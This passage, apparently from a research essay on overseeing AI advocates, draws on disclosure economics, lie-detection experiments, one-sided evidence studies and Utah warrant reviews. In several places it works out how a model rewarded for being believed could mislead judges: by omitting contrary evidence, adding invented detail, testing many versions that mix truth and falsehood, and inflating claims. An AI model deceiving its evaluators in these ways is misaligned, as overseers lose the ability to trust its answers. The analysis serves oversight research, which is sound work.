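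Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful acceptance the worse error in training because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongful rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. The incentive formula, however, gives both errors equal weight. Accepting one more false claim per hundred reduces the incentive by 0.01, and so does rejecting one more true claim per hundred. Their argument is more convincing for a model that produces few correct answers, because it then learns mostly from wrongly accepted ones.

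### What the judge can infer from an omission

So far we have assumed that the judge accepts or rejects each claim whole, but a lone advocate can also mislead by leaving things out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much weight the judge should give an omission.

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. If it is false, some piece of contrary evidence exists, and a dishonest advocate hides it with probability h. If the claim is true, there is nothing to hide. The judge hears no contrary evidence. That was certain to happen if the claim is true and had probability h if it is false, so the probability that the claim is true becomes

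0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5h) = 1/(1 + h)

If the advocate hides contrary evidence 90% of the time (h = 0.9), a case with no visible flaw raises the probability only from 50% to 53%, so the judge learns almost nothing from it. The probability would rise to 67% if the advocate hid contrary evidence half the time, and would stay at 50% if the advocate always hid it.

A judge can go wrong by treating an advocate like an impartial investigator. An investigator who misses contrary evidence one time in five and reports whatever turns up has an h of 0.2, so finding none would raise the probability to 83%. The advocate's statement could be worded identically, so the gap between 83% and the advocate's 53% comes entirely from what the judge knows about how the speaker selects evidence.

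In practice, true claims often have apparent difficulties too. Suppose honest experts volunteer such a difficulty 30% of the time, and dishonest ones accidentally reveal one 10% of the time. A case with no stated difficulty then has probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, so hearing one lowers the judge's probability that the claim is true from 50% to 44%. This holds only if honest experts admit difficulties more often than dishonest ones. If training rewards confident answers, honest experts may learn to leave out difficulties as well, and the difference disappears.

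### When a sceptical judge can force disclosure

Economists have a more hopeful result about hearing one interested party. Suppose a seller can prove how good a product is and may stay silent but can't lie. A fully sceptical buyer assumes that a seller who proves nothing has the worst product, so sellers of the best products show their proof. Sellers of the next best products then have the same reason to show theirs, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers of the worst have nothing to gain from disclosure. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A sceptical buyer would wonder which other charts the salesman could have brought.

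Milgrom and Roberts (1985) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a judge may need no second speaker if the judge reasons strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the party wants. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, adding speakers generally isn't enough, although it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarize the difference in *Sequential Advocacy*: an unsophisticated judge learns only what somebody presents, while a sophisticated one also draws conclusions from what is missing.

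Unravelling stops early if the advocate might have nothing to disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, use a model of this kind, which goes back to the economist Ronald Dye. With probability k the advocate has evidence, and it can either show the evidence or pretend to have none. It hides evidence that would leave the judge below some threshold. If π is the judge's prior probability, F is the chance that evidence falls below the threshold, and m is the average belief that such evidence would have produced, the judge's belief after hearing nothing is

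[(1 − k)π + kFm] / (1 − k + kF)

The first term covers advocates that have no evidence, and the second covers those that are hiding it. The advocate gains by hiding any evidence that would leave the judge below the estimate the judge would form after silence, so the threshold for disclosure equals that estimate. Suppose the prior is 50%, disclosure itself carries no penalty, and the evidence is equally likely to leave the judge at any probability from 0 to 100%. If the advocate has evidence 75% of the time, it hides whatever would leave the judge below 33%, and a judge who hears nothing should estimate 33%. If it has evidence 99% of the time, both figures fall to 9%. The advocate discloses everything only when the judge is certain that it has evidence.

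The story experiment at New York University meets some of these conditions. The judge knows that the consultant has evidence and wants to win, and the verified quotations come close to evidence that an advocate can withhold but not forge. But the length limit prevents even an honest consultant from showing everything, so the judge can't be sure why a quotation is missing. The judge also doesn't know which passages exist, and the consultant's remarks between the quotations may be false.

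A user who asks a chatbot a hard question is in a weaker position. The model may lack the information to answer, which is Dye's problem, and the user may be unable to check either the incentives behind the answer or the argument for it. Full scepticism is hard even in good conditions, and people in laboratory tests of the disclosure result are usually less sceptical than the theory requires.

Suppose a fully sceptical judge rejects every answer that lacks decisive proof. If such proof exists for 60% of right answers and for no wrong ones, T is 0.6, L is 1 and the incentive for truth is 0.6, twelve times what the very credulous judge offers. Accuracy would be 80% where half the claims are honest but only 62% where 95% are, because the judge rejects so many true claims. If advocates for wrong answers can produce something that passes for decisive proof half the time, the incentive drops to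 0.1, and the policy is close to blanket distrust. The policy therefore depends on the judge's ability to recognise proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses this by making acceptance depend only on checks the claim has passed, each with a known upper limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. The model's eloquence then has no effect on acceptance, but somebody has to find checks with such limits for the question at hand.

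In theory, the judge learns much less when nobody can check the advocate's claims. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a single biased expert withholds substantial information from a decision maker, even though the expert in their model is perfectly informed. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which an AI agent can lie but gives up some of its reward for accuracy by doing so. The overseer who gives that reward also uses the agent's reports to decide what to approve, and the agent wants approval, so its two motives conflict.

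Penalizing lies would help in the example with 100 questions. On the 20 awkward ones, lying raises the advocate's chance of being believed from 75% to 90%, so an expected penalty of more than 15% of the reward for being believed makes telling the truth the better choice. Exposing one lie in ten and deducting twice the reward each time would be enough. But the overseer must eventually learn the truth about some answers, and that may be impossible for the hardest questions.

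### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

The disclosure models assume the advocate already has its evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider who will search for it. A decision maker must choose policy A, policy B or the status quo, and can hire people to look for evidence in favour of A and of B. As Beniers and colleagues explain the model, the decision maker can base pay on the decision but not on the information people find, because decisions are easier to verify. The decision maker keeps the status quo if the search turns up evidence for both A and B, which cancels out, or if it turns up nothing.

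A bonus paid only when A or B wins discourages a single investigator from being thorough. Suppose a search on either side succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the other. Searching one side earns the bonus 60% of the time. Searching both takes twice the work and earns it only 48% of the time, because two discoveries cancel each other and neither side wins. Raising the bonus makes the second search even less attractive.

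If each search succeeds only 25% of the time, a large enough bonus will persuade one investigator to look on both sides. If each search costs 1 unit, the decision maker would pay an average of 3 units for the two searches. Two advocates, each paid a bonus only if their own side wins, would do the same work for an average of 2 units. Beniers and colleagues add that if the search takes time, it can be cheaper to let one advocate finish before the other starts, because the second advocate's bonus can then depend on what the first one found. The drawback is a slower decision or less evidence.

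The argument is about effort, so it applies more to an AI system that must run tests or search the literature than to a consultant who has already read the story. It also compares two advocates with one impartial investigator. A lone advocate is worse than either, since it has no reason to look for contrary evidence and good reason to conceal any it finds. In the version Beniers and colleagues analyse, nobody can forge or conceal evidence, which removes the problem that a judge of a lone advocate faces.

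When advocates can conceal evidence, adding an opponent can leave the judge worse informed than a single advocate would, even if the two want opposite verdicts. Kartik and colleagues studied advocates who hold different evidence and pay a cost to disclose it, such as lawyers' fees for sorting documents. Each advocate expects the other's evidence to move the judge somewhat closer to the truth anyway, so paying to disclose favourable evidence gains less than it would in a one-sided hearing, and each discloses less. When disclosure is free, the opponent doesn't affect what an advocate discloses, and the judge gains a second source. When concealment is costly instead, an opponent makes each advocate disclose more. As an example of such a cost, Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015, after the company had failed for 11 years to report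 hundreds of death and injury claims.

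## Laboratory experiments on whether people notice lies

Most estimates of how well people detect lies come from experiments in which volunteers record honest and dishonest messages and strangers judge which are which. In a typical study, 41 judges each assess 16 messages of about 52 seconds each, half of which are lies.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of lie-detection experiments, written between 1941 and 2005, with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They accepted 61.3% of the honest messages and caught 47.6% of the lies, so they judged about 57% of messages to be honest.

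That is a mild truth-bias. The judges' larger weakness was low sensitivity, with an average d' of 0.24, compared with 0.76 for the credulous judge in the first section. Correcting the truth-bias would hardly have helped them. Bond and DePaulo calculate that an unbiased judge with a d' of 0.24 would be right 54.8% of the time, compared with the 54.5% that judges in the same studies achieved. The incentive for truth was only 0.09.

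The experiments differed more in how trusting the judges were than in how accurate they were. After allowing for chance, the share of "true" verdicts had a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points across studies, compared with 4.5 for accuracy. The correlation between the two was close to zero (−0.008). In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to reject more truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that these differences came largely from the judges' threshold for saying "lie" (their criterion).

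They also warn against dismissing the 54%. Truths and lies differed in apparent honesty by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. So people do detect some difference between truths and lies, but it is of little use in judging a single message.

### What the average covers

Accuracy stayed within a few points of 50% under quite different conditions.

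| Condition | "True" verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 52% | 51% |
| Sound only | 59% | 53% |
| Picture and sound | 56% | 54% |
| Speaker talks to the judge | 65% | 52% |
| Speaker talks to someone else | 56% | 54% |
| Judges without relevant experience | 56% | 53% |
| Police officers, auditors and other experts | 52% | 55% |

These rows compare different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. When experts and other people judged the same messages, the experts were no more accurate.

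The row about speakers who talk to the judge is most relevant to consultancy, where the judge questions the expert in person. It rests on few studies, but controlled comparisons agree with it. People talking to a speaker believe the speaker more than onlookers do, and there is no clear difference in accuracy. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people don't want to imply that their partner is a liar. If that is the reason, the effect may be weaker when the partner is software.

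Most AI advocates write, so results for transcripts are relevant here. In ten comparisons, judges told truths from lies better with a transcript than with silent video. They did about as well with a transcript as with sound. They were less inclined to believe a transcript than a recording with picture and sound, although only five comparisons tested this.

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges received training, used a polygraph or similar aid, or already knew the speaker. Their 54% accuracy figure therefore applies to unaided people judging strangers on the spot, not to people who can look things up. Only about 12% of the groups of judges had any special incentive to get the answers right.

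### The veracity effect

Levine, Park and Steven McCornack documented the veracity effect, the gap between people's accuracy on truths and on lies, in three experiments in 1999. Their judges recognised truths much more often than chance, but often did significantly worse than chance on lies. Judges who readily believe what they are told can score this low on lies without misreading the signs of deception.

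Overall accuracy also rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, as the Park–Levine formula predicts if accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies each stay the same. Levine and colleagues later tested this with live conversations in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people. The average correlation between the share of honest messages and accuracy was 0.61, and it made no difference whether the judge took part in the conversation or only watched.

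The straight line suggests that judges didn't grow much stricter as lies became more common. But judges who never find out which verdicts were wrong have little chance to learn how common lies are, so the result may not hold for judges who get regular feedback.

Few experiments vary the proportion of lies. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's data, 343 judged sets of statements that were exactly half lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses those data with this convention in mind. When half the statements are lies, trusting and wary judges can be equally accurate.

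### How often deception comes to mind unprompted

The judges in all these studies knew that some messages might be lies, because the researchers asked them to say which. Clare's *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (2014) starts from an earlier finding that people in typical lie-detection experiments seldom think about honesty unless prompted. Since people do wonder about honesty in ordinary life, Clare tested whether having a personal stake in the outcome leads them to do so. Clare and Levine's *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) reports that unprompted assessments of honesty are rare.

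Levine and two other colleagues used online videos to look for the limits of this default. Viewers showed little disbelief in any of the videos except a satirical one. Extreme implausibility usually overcame the default, but not always.

In truth-default theory, a question such as "Is this a lie?" acts as a trigger, so the judge starts weighing evidence that would otherwise have gone unexamined. Ito and Morinaga (2016), in *Effects of experimental procedures on lie recognition*, raise the possibility that thinking about lies may also make people raise their estimate of how often others lie. That would give them a stricter criterion even if they examined the message no more closely.

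The laboratory figures probably overstate how many lies people catch in daily life and understate how many truths they accept. The same caution applies to human evaluations of AI systems. Asking raters whether an answer is true prompts them to consider that it might be false. Raters who are asked only which of two answers is more helpful may never consider that both could be false.

### Raising suspicion by instruction

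If asking the question reduces default credulity, an explicit warning might reduce it further. McCornack and Levine tested this in 1990 with 107 unmarried couples. Their paper, *When lovers become leery*, reports that suspicion made people substantially better at detecting a partner's deception under certain conditions. According to Levine, the warning reduced truth-bias but didn't eliminate it.

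The finding that suspicion improves accuracy has held up less well. McCornack and Levine had proposed that moderate suspicion works best. Levine says he reinterpreted their results about ten years later, after Park proposed the veracity effect. Suspicion may only make people say "lie" more often, and whether that raises their accuracy score depends on how many of the messages are lies.

Rachel Kim and Levine compared the two explanations in 2011. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 people, who then watched recorded interviews in which the speakers denied having cheated. The results fitted the second explanation better, because suspicion made people more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With only about 30 people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain in sensitivity. Several other studies found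 that suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, while others found some effect. The evidence that suspicion lowers truth-bias is much more consistent.

In these experiments, suspicion seems mainly to have made judges distrust speakers in general, whether or not they were lying. That may be partly because the recordings contained so little for a suspicious judge to examine. Levine expects careful thought to help only when what the speaker says contains useful evidence.

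Some results suggest that distrust can make people worse at detecting lies. In two experiments that Stel and colleagues published in 2020, distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in the first and 2.09 in the second. Trusting participants in the first experiment correctly rated liars as more deceitful. Stel and colleagues thought distrust made people rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine replied that cues such as blinking or looking away are uninformative, so relying on them should lower accuracy only to chance.

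Levine also argued that such large reversals conflict with hundreds of earlier results, but most of those studies did not try to make anyone distrustful, which weakens the argument. His other explanation is more persuasive. An experiment with few speakers may happen to include several smooth liars or awkward truth-tellers. Levine notes that most studies have fewer speakers than judges. Adding more judges gives a more precise estimate of how people react to those few speakers, but little information about how they would react to others.

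### How often people lie

Believing people by default works well in everyday life if lies are rare, so several researchers have tried to count them. The best-known attempt is a 1996 diary study by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, in which 77 students recorded an average of 1.96 lies a day and 70 people from the local community averaged 0.97. Many later writers took this to mean that everybody tells one or two lies a day.

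In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) put the question to a much larger sample of 1,000 American adults in an online survey. The question about lying came between questions about cat litter and water softeners. After reading a neutral definition of lying that covered white lies and omissions, respondents reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, both face to face and by other means.

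The average was 1.65 lies, close to the diary figures, but it describes few respondents because 59.9% reported none. About 5% of the sample told half of all the lies, and 1% told nearly a quarter. The most lies anyone reported was 53. Serota and colleagues found the same skew when they reanalysed earlier research and surveyed students.

A one-day survey can't distinguish people who lie often from people who happened to lie often that day. A later study followed 632 people for 91 days and recorded 116,366 lies, about two per person per day. Roughly three quarters of the participants lied infrequently throughout. Stable differences between people explained about 58% of the variation in lying, and day-to-day changes explained the rest. Levine, quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where he works, said the top 1% told more than 15 lies a day.

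All these counts rely on people reporting their own lies, and frequent liars may report too few. People who mislead without thinking of it as lying would also report too few. But the skew has appeared in both daily diaries and one-off surveys, so it is unlikely to be a product of one method.

In the 91-day study, lies made up 7% of all communication, and nearly 90% of them were white lies. A listener who met lies at that rate and judged statements as people do in the laboratory would be right only about 60% of the time and would reject 39% of honest statements. Believing everything would make the listener right 93% of the time. People couldn't hold an ordinary conversation while disbelieving so much of it, so they must use a far laxer criterion for belief in everyday life than in experiments.

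The skew limits how far a listener can rely on the general rate of lying. Serota and Levine (2014) note that the base rate changes considerably when the speaker is a prolific liar. Someone who deals with many people can expect mostly honesty, but someone who depends on a single source needs that source's own record. A judge who repeatedly hears one AI system depends on a single source, and cannot infer how often that system is wrong from how honest people are on average.

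### Detail, context and questioning

People may judge so badly from recordings because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are hardly any right ones. Hartwig and Bond compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), using four meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), and found that judges rely more on the more informative cues, which counts against the first explanation. Behaviour reveals little about whether someone is lying. An earlier review examined 158 possible cues and found that most had no connection with lying, and the others generally had only a weak one.

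They also found that judges' impressions that a speaker was being deceptive correlated strongly (0.59) with impressions that the speaker was incompetent. An expert who sounds capable is therefore more likely to be believed, whichever answer the expert defends.

The words themselves are more useful. Liars tend to give less detail and contradict themselves more, and people who are better at detecting lies pay more attention to what the speaker says. In 2023, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues tested a simple rule of judging a statement only by how detailed it is. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) lists this rule among several methods that can bring human accuracy to around 70%. If the errors fall equally on truths and lies, 70% accuracy means a d' of about 1.05, more than four times Bond and DePaulo's average. A change of criterion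 alone could not produce such a gain in sensitivity.

The rule may help partly by making judges ignore other information. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a computer model classified 69% of statements correctly from their text. When people could adjust or overrule the model's verdicts, accuracy fell to chance.

In Loconte and colleagues' own experiment, 373 people judged statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, with advice from what they thought was an AI lie detector. Some were told it was 54% accurate and others 89%. The second group followed its advice more closely. But the more confident the detector's verdict, the further people departed from it, especially when the verdict was that somebody was lying. The researchers attribute this partly to people overrating their own ability, and suggest that reluctance to accuse someone also plays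 a part.

Detail is also a cue that a capable liar can supply. It helps in judging people because inventing particulars takes effort and risks contradiction. A language model can easily add names, dates and quantities to a false account, and a judge who had learned to trust detail would believe the advocate more as a result.

Context is harder to fake, provided it doesn't come from the speaker. Levine argues that people detect lies much better than the usual experiments suggest when they can weigh motives, use what they already know and check facts. This view fits an experiment Street describes, in which people who knew a speaker's incentives judged almost perfectly. It also fits Bond and DePaulo's observation that in practice people usually discover lies through physical evidence or other people, which can take days, weeks or months.

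Questioning can produce new evidence. In one experiment, 104 people had a chance to cheat for a cash prize, and interviewers then questioned them in one of four ways. Another 157 people watched the recordings and judged who was honest, and they were right 72% of the time. Excluding confessions lowered their accuracy to 70%, and also adjusting for the proportion of honest speakers lowered it to 62%. That is still better than 54%, but the two adjustments removed more than half of the apparent gain.

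The style of questioning had little effect on how accurately the viewers judged, but a large effect on what the speakers admitted. When interviewers claimed to have evidence that they didn't have, 80% of the interviews ended in a confession, compared with 20% when the questions were not accusatory. The method works by persuading the speaker to stop lying. A consultant assigned to defend a false answer has no comparable reason to stop, and neither does a model rewarded for being believed, so the 62% is the more relevant figure for a judge facing either of them.

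### How laboratory lies differ from a lone advocate's

In an essay for the National Communication Association, Levine sets three conditions for a realistic experiment. The researchers must know the truth for certain, the speakers must decide for themselves whether to lie, and the speakers must care whether anyone believes them. He says most experiments don't meet these conditions. In his own studies at Michigan State University, he tries to meet them by recruiting people for what they think is research on teamwork and pairing them with a partner who secretly works for the experimenters.

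Low stakes probably explain little of the poor accuracy, though they are a common criticism of these experiments. Bond and DePaulo cite studies of murderers' lies and of lies in criminal interrogations, and find that accuracy with high-stakes lies is still within a few points of 50%. Speakers who are highly motivated to be believed look less honest whether or not they are lying. Preparation matters a little more than stakes. In controlled comparisons, judges found planned messages harder to classify and more believable than unplanned ones, and an AI system can prepare everything it writes.

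Instructing people to lie fixes how many of them lie and removes the choice that incentives would normally influence. *Why Don't People Lie More* describes an experiment that shows why this choice matters. Students recorded one true and one false video about a news event, 200 videos in all, and had an incentive to be believed in both. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67% of the time and the false ones 51% of the time. The viewers, who had an incentive to judge correctly, did little better than chance.

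These students overestimated the advantage of being honest, which they put at 16 percentage points. A mistake like this may keep some people honest, because they expect to be caught lying more often than they would be. Training doesn't restrain a model in this way, because its reward depends on how often judges actually believe it.

Liars in most experiments also get only one attempt, with no chance to find out which version judges would have believed. Most designs treat each message as wholly true or wholly false, although many real deceptions put a few false details into a true account. Loconte and colleagues used statements of this kind. A model trained against a judge's ratings could try thousands of versions and keep whichever mixture of truth and falsehood the judge accepts most often. Against such an advocate, even the small sensitivity to lies that people show in the laboratory could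 disappear.

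## Hearing only one side: experiments and court records

A lone advocate can mislead by omission without saying anything false. In experiments on one-sided evidence, people don't allow enough for what is missing, even when they know they have heard only one side. Courts that hear only one party face the same problem with more at stake.

### People who know they have heard half a case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short summaries of six legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a union representative visits a drugstore and talks to employees on the shop floor, as he has done for three years. The manager tells him to use a back room, which the union contract allows, and has him arrested when he refuses. He sues for false arrest.

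Some students acted as "jurors". They read a neutral summary and both sides' arguments, then voted. The others read the summary alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The researchers made it easy to allow for the arguments a student hadn't seen. The arguments added no facts to the summary, and most of them were easy to guess from it. The researchers also told students repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and explained that the side each student saw was chosen at random.

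Students predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's. Jurors predicted 11.3. If the students had fully allowed for the arguments they hadn't read, their two averages would have been about the same.

The gap was wider in a second version, where 203 students watched actors playing the lawyers argue for nearly four minutes each. Students who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes, and those who heard only the defendant's predicted 7.7. In the written cases, the gap was largest when the jurors were evenly split and both sides had persuasive arguments.

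Hearing one side also made people slightly too sure of themselves. Each student gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number of votes. In the written cases, the ranges averaged 10.4 votes after one side and 11.1 after both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate overall. The difference is small, but the one-sided ranges should have been wider, because a missing argument adds uncertainty. Brenner and colleagues think people are more confident when the evidence is consistent, and one side's case contains nothing that conflicts with it. When asked directly, 60% of another group expected to be more confident after seeing both sides, so most people knew that one-sided evidence should leave them less sure, even if they didn't apply this to their predictions.

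In the last experiment, 149 students read one side of each of two cases. Half of them first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This question cut the bias by more than half, from a gap of 7.1 votes between the two sides to 2.7. On average, these students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, which suggests that the other students' bias came more from failing to think about the other side than from underrating it.

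This looks like better judgement rather than general caution. Chance decided which side each student read, so the whole gap was error. Averaged over the two sides, the predictions of students who answered the question differed by about four votes between the two cases, compared with about three for the other students, so they weren't just moving toward the middle. But there were only two cases, and the students were predicting a vote, not working out what was true. They had also read a neutral summary, which they could use to imagine the missing arguments. A judge who can't read the story that an expert is quoting has much less information for doing that.

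### Too little suspicion of silence

In theory, a fully sceptical audience can force an interested party to disclose everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld.

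Suppose a sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can show it or stay silent. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses higher. If senders hide only 1s and 2s, the hidden numbers average 1.5. If the receiver guesses 1.5 after a silence, a sender with a 2 earns more by showing it. But if the receiver is credulous and guesses 2.5, that sender earns more by staying silent.

The senders in the experiment seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted largely on their stated beliefs, so the problem was mainly what they believed about silent senders.

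Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism among receivers who didn't get repeated feedback. That suggests people can learn what silence means if they repeatedly find out what silent senders were hiding. They need not come to distrust everything, because they can grow more suspicious of silence while still believing every number a sender shows. But someone who accepts a chatbot's one-sided answer seldom learns what it left out.

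### Telling people about the adviser's motive

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that telling people their adviser has a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. Under Levine's truth-default theory, disclosure ought to protect them, because a visible motive for lying is one of the triggers for suspicion.

In one experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators in a game about the value of coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, after reading an adviser's suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one group, estimators saw a note about this conflict of interest in large bold type under the suggestion.

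The jars were worth an average of $18.16. Cain gives the full results in a doctoral dissertation.

| | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Error measured against unconflicted advisers' own valuations | $3.41 | $4.52 | $6.20 |

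Disclosure made the advice worse by $4.00. Estimators who were told of the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who weren't, which could be chance and wasn't enough to offset the worse advice. People who know that advice is inflated still don't know how much to subtract. Individual errors were largest in the group told of the conflict, even though its average estimate of $18.14 was almost exactly right.

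Almost everyone undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators towards the true value. Cain and colleagues therefore also compared the estimates with what advisers without a conflict privately thought the jars were worth, as shown in the last row of the table. Disclosure increased the error on both measures.

They suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Some may have felt less guilty because estimators had been warned. Others may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The second could apply to an AI advocate even if it feels no guilt. If judges routinely discount its claims, training that rewards it for being believed could teach it to make stronger ones.

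People who receive advice may also find it hard to ignore a number after hearing it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the person suggesting the figure wanted them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. Their answers still moved strongly toward the suggested figures, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

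Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar task online, with simulated advice set at the average suggestions from the original experiment. People's estimates differed from the unconflicted advisers' valuations by $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. The last group received the most inflated suggestions, so the result confirms that people fail to correct for worse advice but doesn't show that the disclosure itself misleads them.

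Robertson also found that disclosure helped people who also had access to an unbiased adviser. They could use the warning to decide whom to believe, whereas someone with only one adviser can only believe that adviser less. Disclosure may hurt people when a conflicted adviser gives good advice, because they discount advice they should have accepted.

Disclosure has worked better in some other experiments, where people got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect, or where people could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to real life. The advisers in those experiments knew the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was a lie. A doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug may well believe in it, and it is hard to show otherwise. It is similarly hard to show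 that an advocate who leaves something out is being dishonest. Reputation may not be enough either. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied coin-jar advisers with reputations to protect, and still warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

Another obstacle, described by Cain and Banker, is that after a disclosure people sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing would look like an accusation. This pressure weakens when they can refuse without the adviser knowing, and it may matter less with software because few people are likely to worry about offending a program.

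### Search warrants in Utah

Courts sometimes have to decide after hearing only one party. To get a search warrant in the United States, a police officer swears an affidavit, a written statement explaining why a search is likely to turn up evidence of a crime. The standard is "probable cause", which is well short of proof. The person whose home or phone the police want to search isn't there to object, and usually doesn't know about the request.

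de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that officers filed through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed them. They approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The system recorded when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided, and the median review took three minutes. Judges opened and decided one application in ten within a minute. More than 3,000 approvals took less than that, according to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026).

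After comparing review times with the length and complexity of the affidavits, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of those they approved. They also read a random sample of approved applications and found that some were unconstitutionally vague and others relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors. Reviews were also quick before electronic systems. Researchers who observed 84 warrant proceedings in the early 1980s recorded a median time of two minutes and twelve seconds.

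Some fast reviews have innocent explanations. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that a judge spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before allowing police to search a massage parlour. Court officials told the newspaper that a judge who has already rejected an application needs to check only the changes in the new version, and that officers on a large investigation may put the same facts in several affidavits. De Figueiredo and colleagues tried to account for both possibilities, and for routine drink-driving warrants, and still reached the same conclusion.

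The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. In a statement for KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), it said that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant, and that the researchers heard about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication but didn't correct them. A 12-minute average is compatible with a three-minute median, since nine reviews of three minutes and one of 93 minutes would produce both. But that wouldn't settle the disagreement about the data.

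### What an approval rate can't show

A 98% approval rate doesn't prove that judges are credulous, because the requests they see have already been selected. Officers know roughly what judges require and have little reason to file a hopeless request, and in some districts prosecutors often check the affidavit first.

The arithmetic of lie detection makes the problem clear. If p is now the share of applications that deserve approval, and T and L are the judge's accuracy on deserving and undeserving ones, then

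approval rate = pT + (1 − p)(1 − L)

A perfect judge and a credulous one can both have a 98% approval rate. The perfect judge approves 98% of applications if 98% deserve it. If only 80% deserve it, a judge who approves all of those and nine in ten of the rest also approves 98%, and that judge is about as credulous as the ones in the earlier examples. Strict judges can even cause high approval rates by teaching officers to apply only when they have a strong case.

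Review times are more informative. A judge who approves applications without reading them gives officers no incentive to be accurate, so any incentive has to come from the threat of a perjury charge or of a defence lawyer challenging the warrant later.

De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges in the same district sometimes differed by 15 or 20 percentage points in how likely they were to approve an application. If those judges saw similar applications, they must have applied different criteria, though this doesn't show which of them was right.

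An outcome test, based on what the searches found, could help. Suppose two judges on the same rota each receive 100 similar applications. The stricter judge approves 80, and 60 of those searches find the evidence the police were looking for. The more lenient judge approves 98, and 62 searches find it. The 18 additional approvals produced only two more successful searches, a success rate of 11%. If they had produced 12, the stricter judge would have been turning away good applications. The test has to use the success rate of the extra approvals because the lenient judge's overall rate of 63% includes many strong applications that any judge would have approved.

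Such a test could use the Utah data, which include officers' lists of what their searches found, but it would have limits. The police compile the lists, nobody learns what a rejected search would have found, and the researchers had timing records for rejected applications but not their text. Because probable cause is a low standard, a search that finds nothing may still have been reasonable to approve.

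### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

A judge who reads every word of an affidavit still can't see what the officer left out. An omission is more likely to go unnoticed at the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Most targets of its orders never learn of them, whereas the targets of ordinary searches usually find out afterwards and can challenge the warrant if prosecutors charge them.

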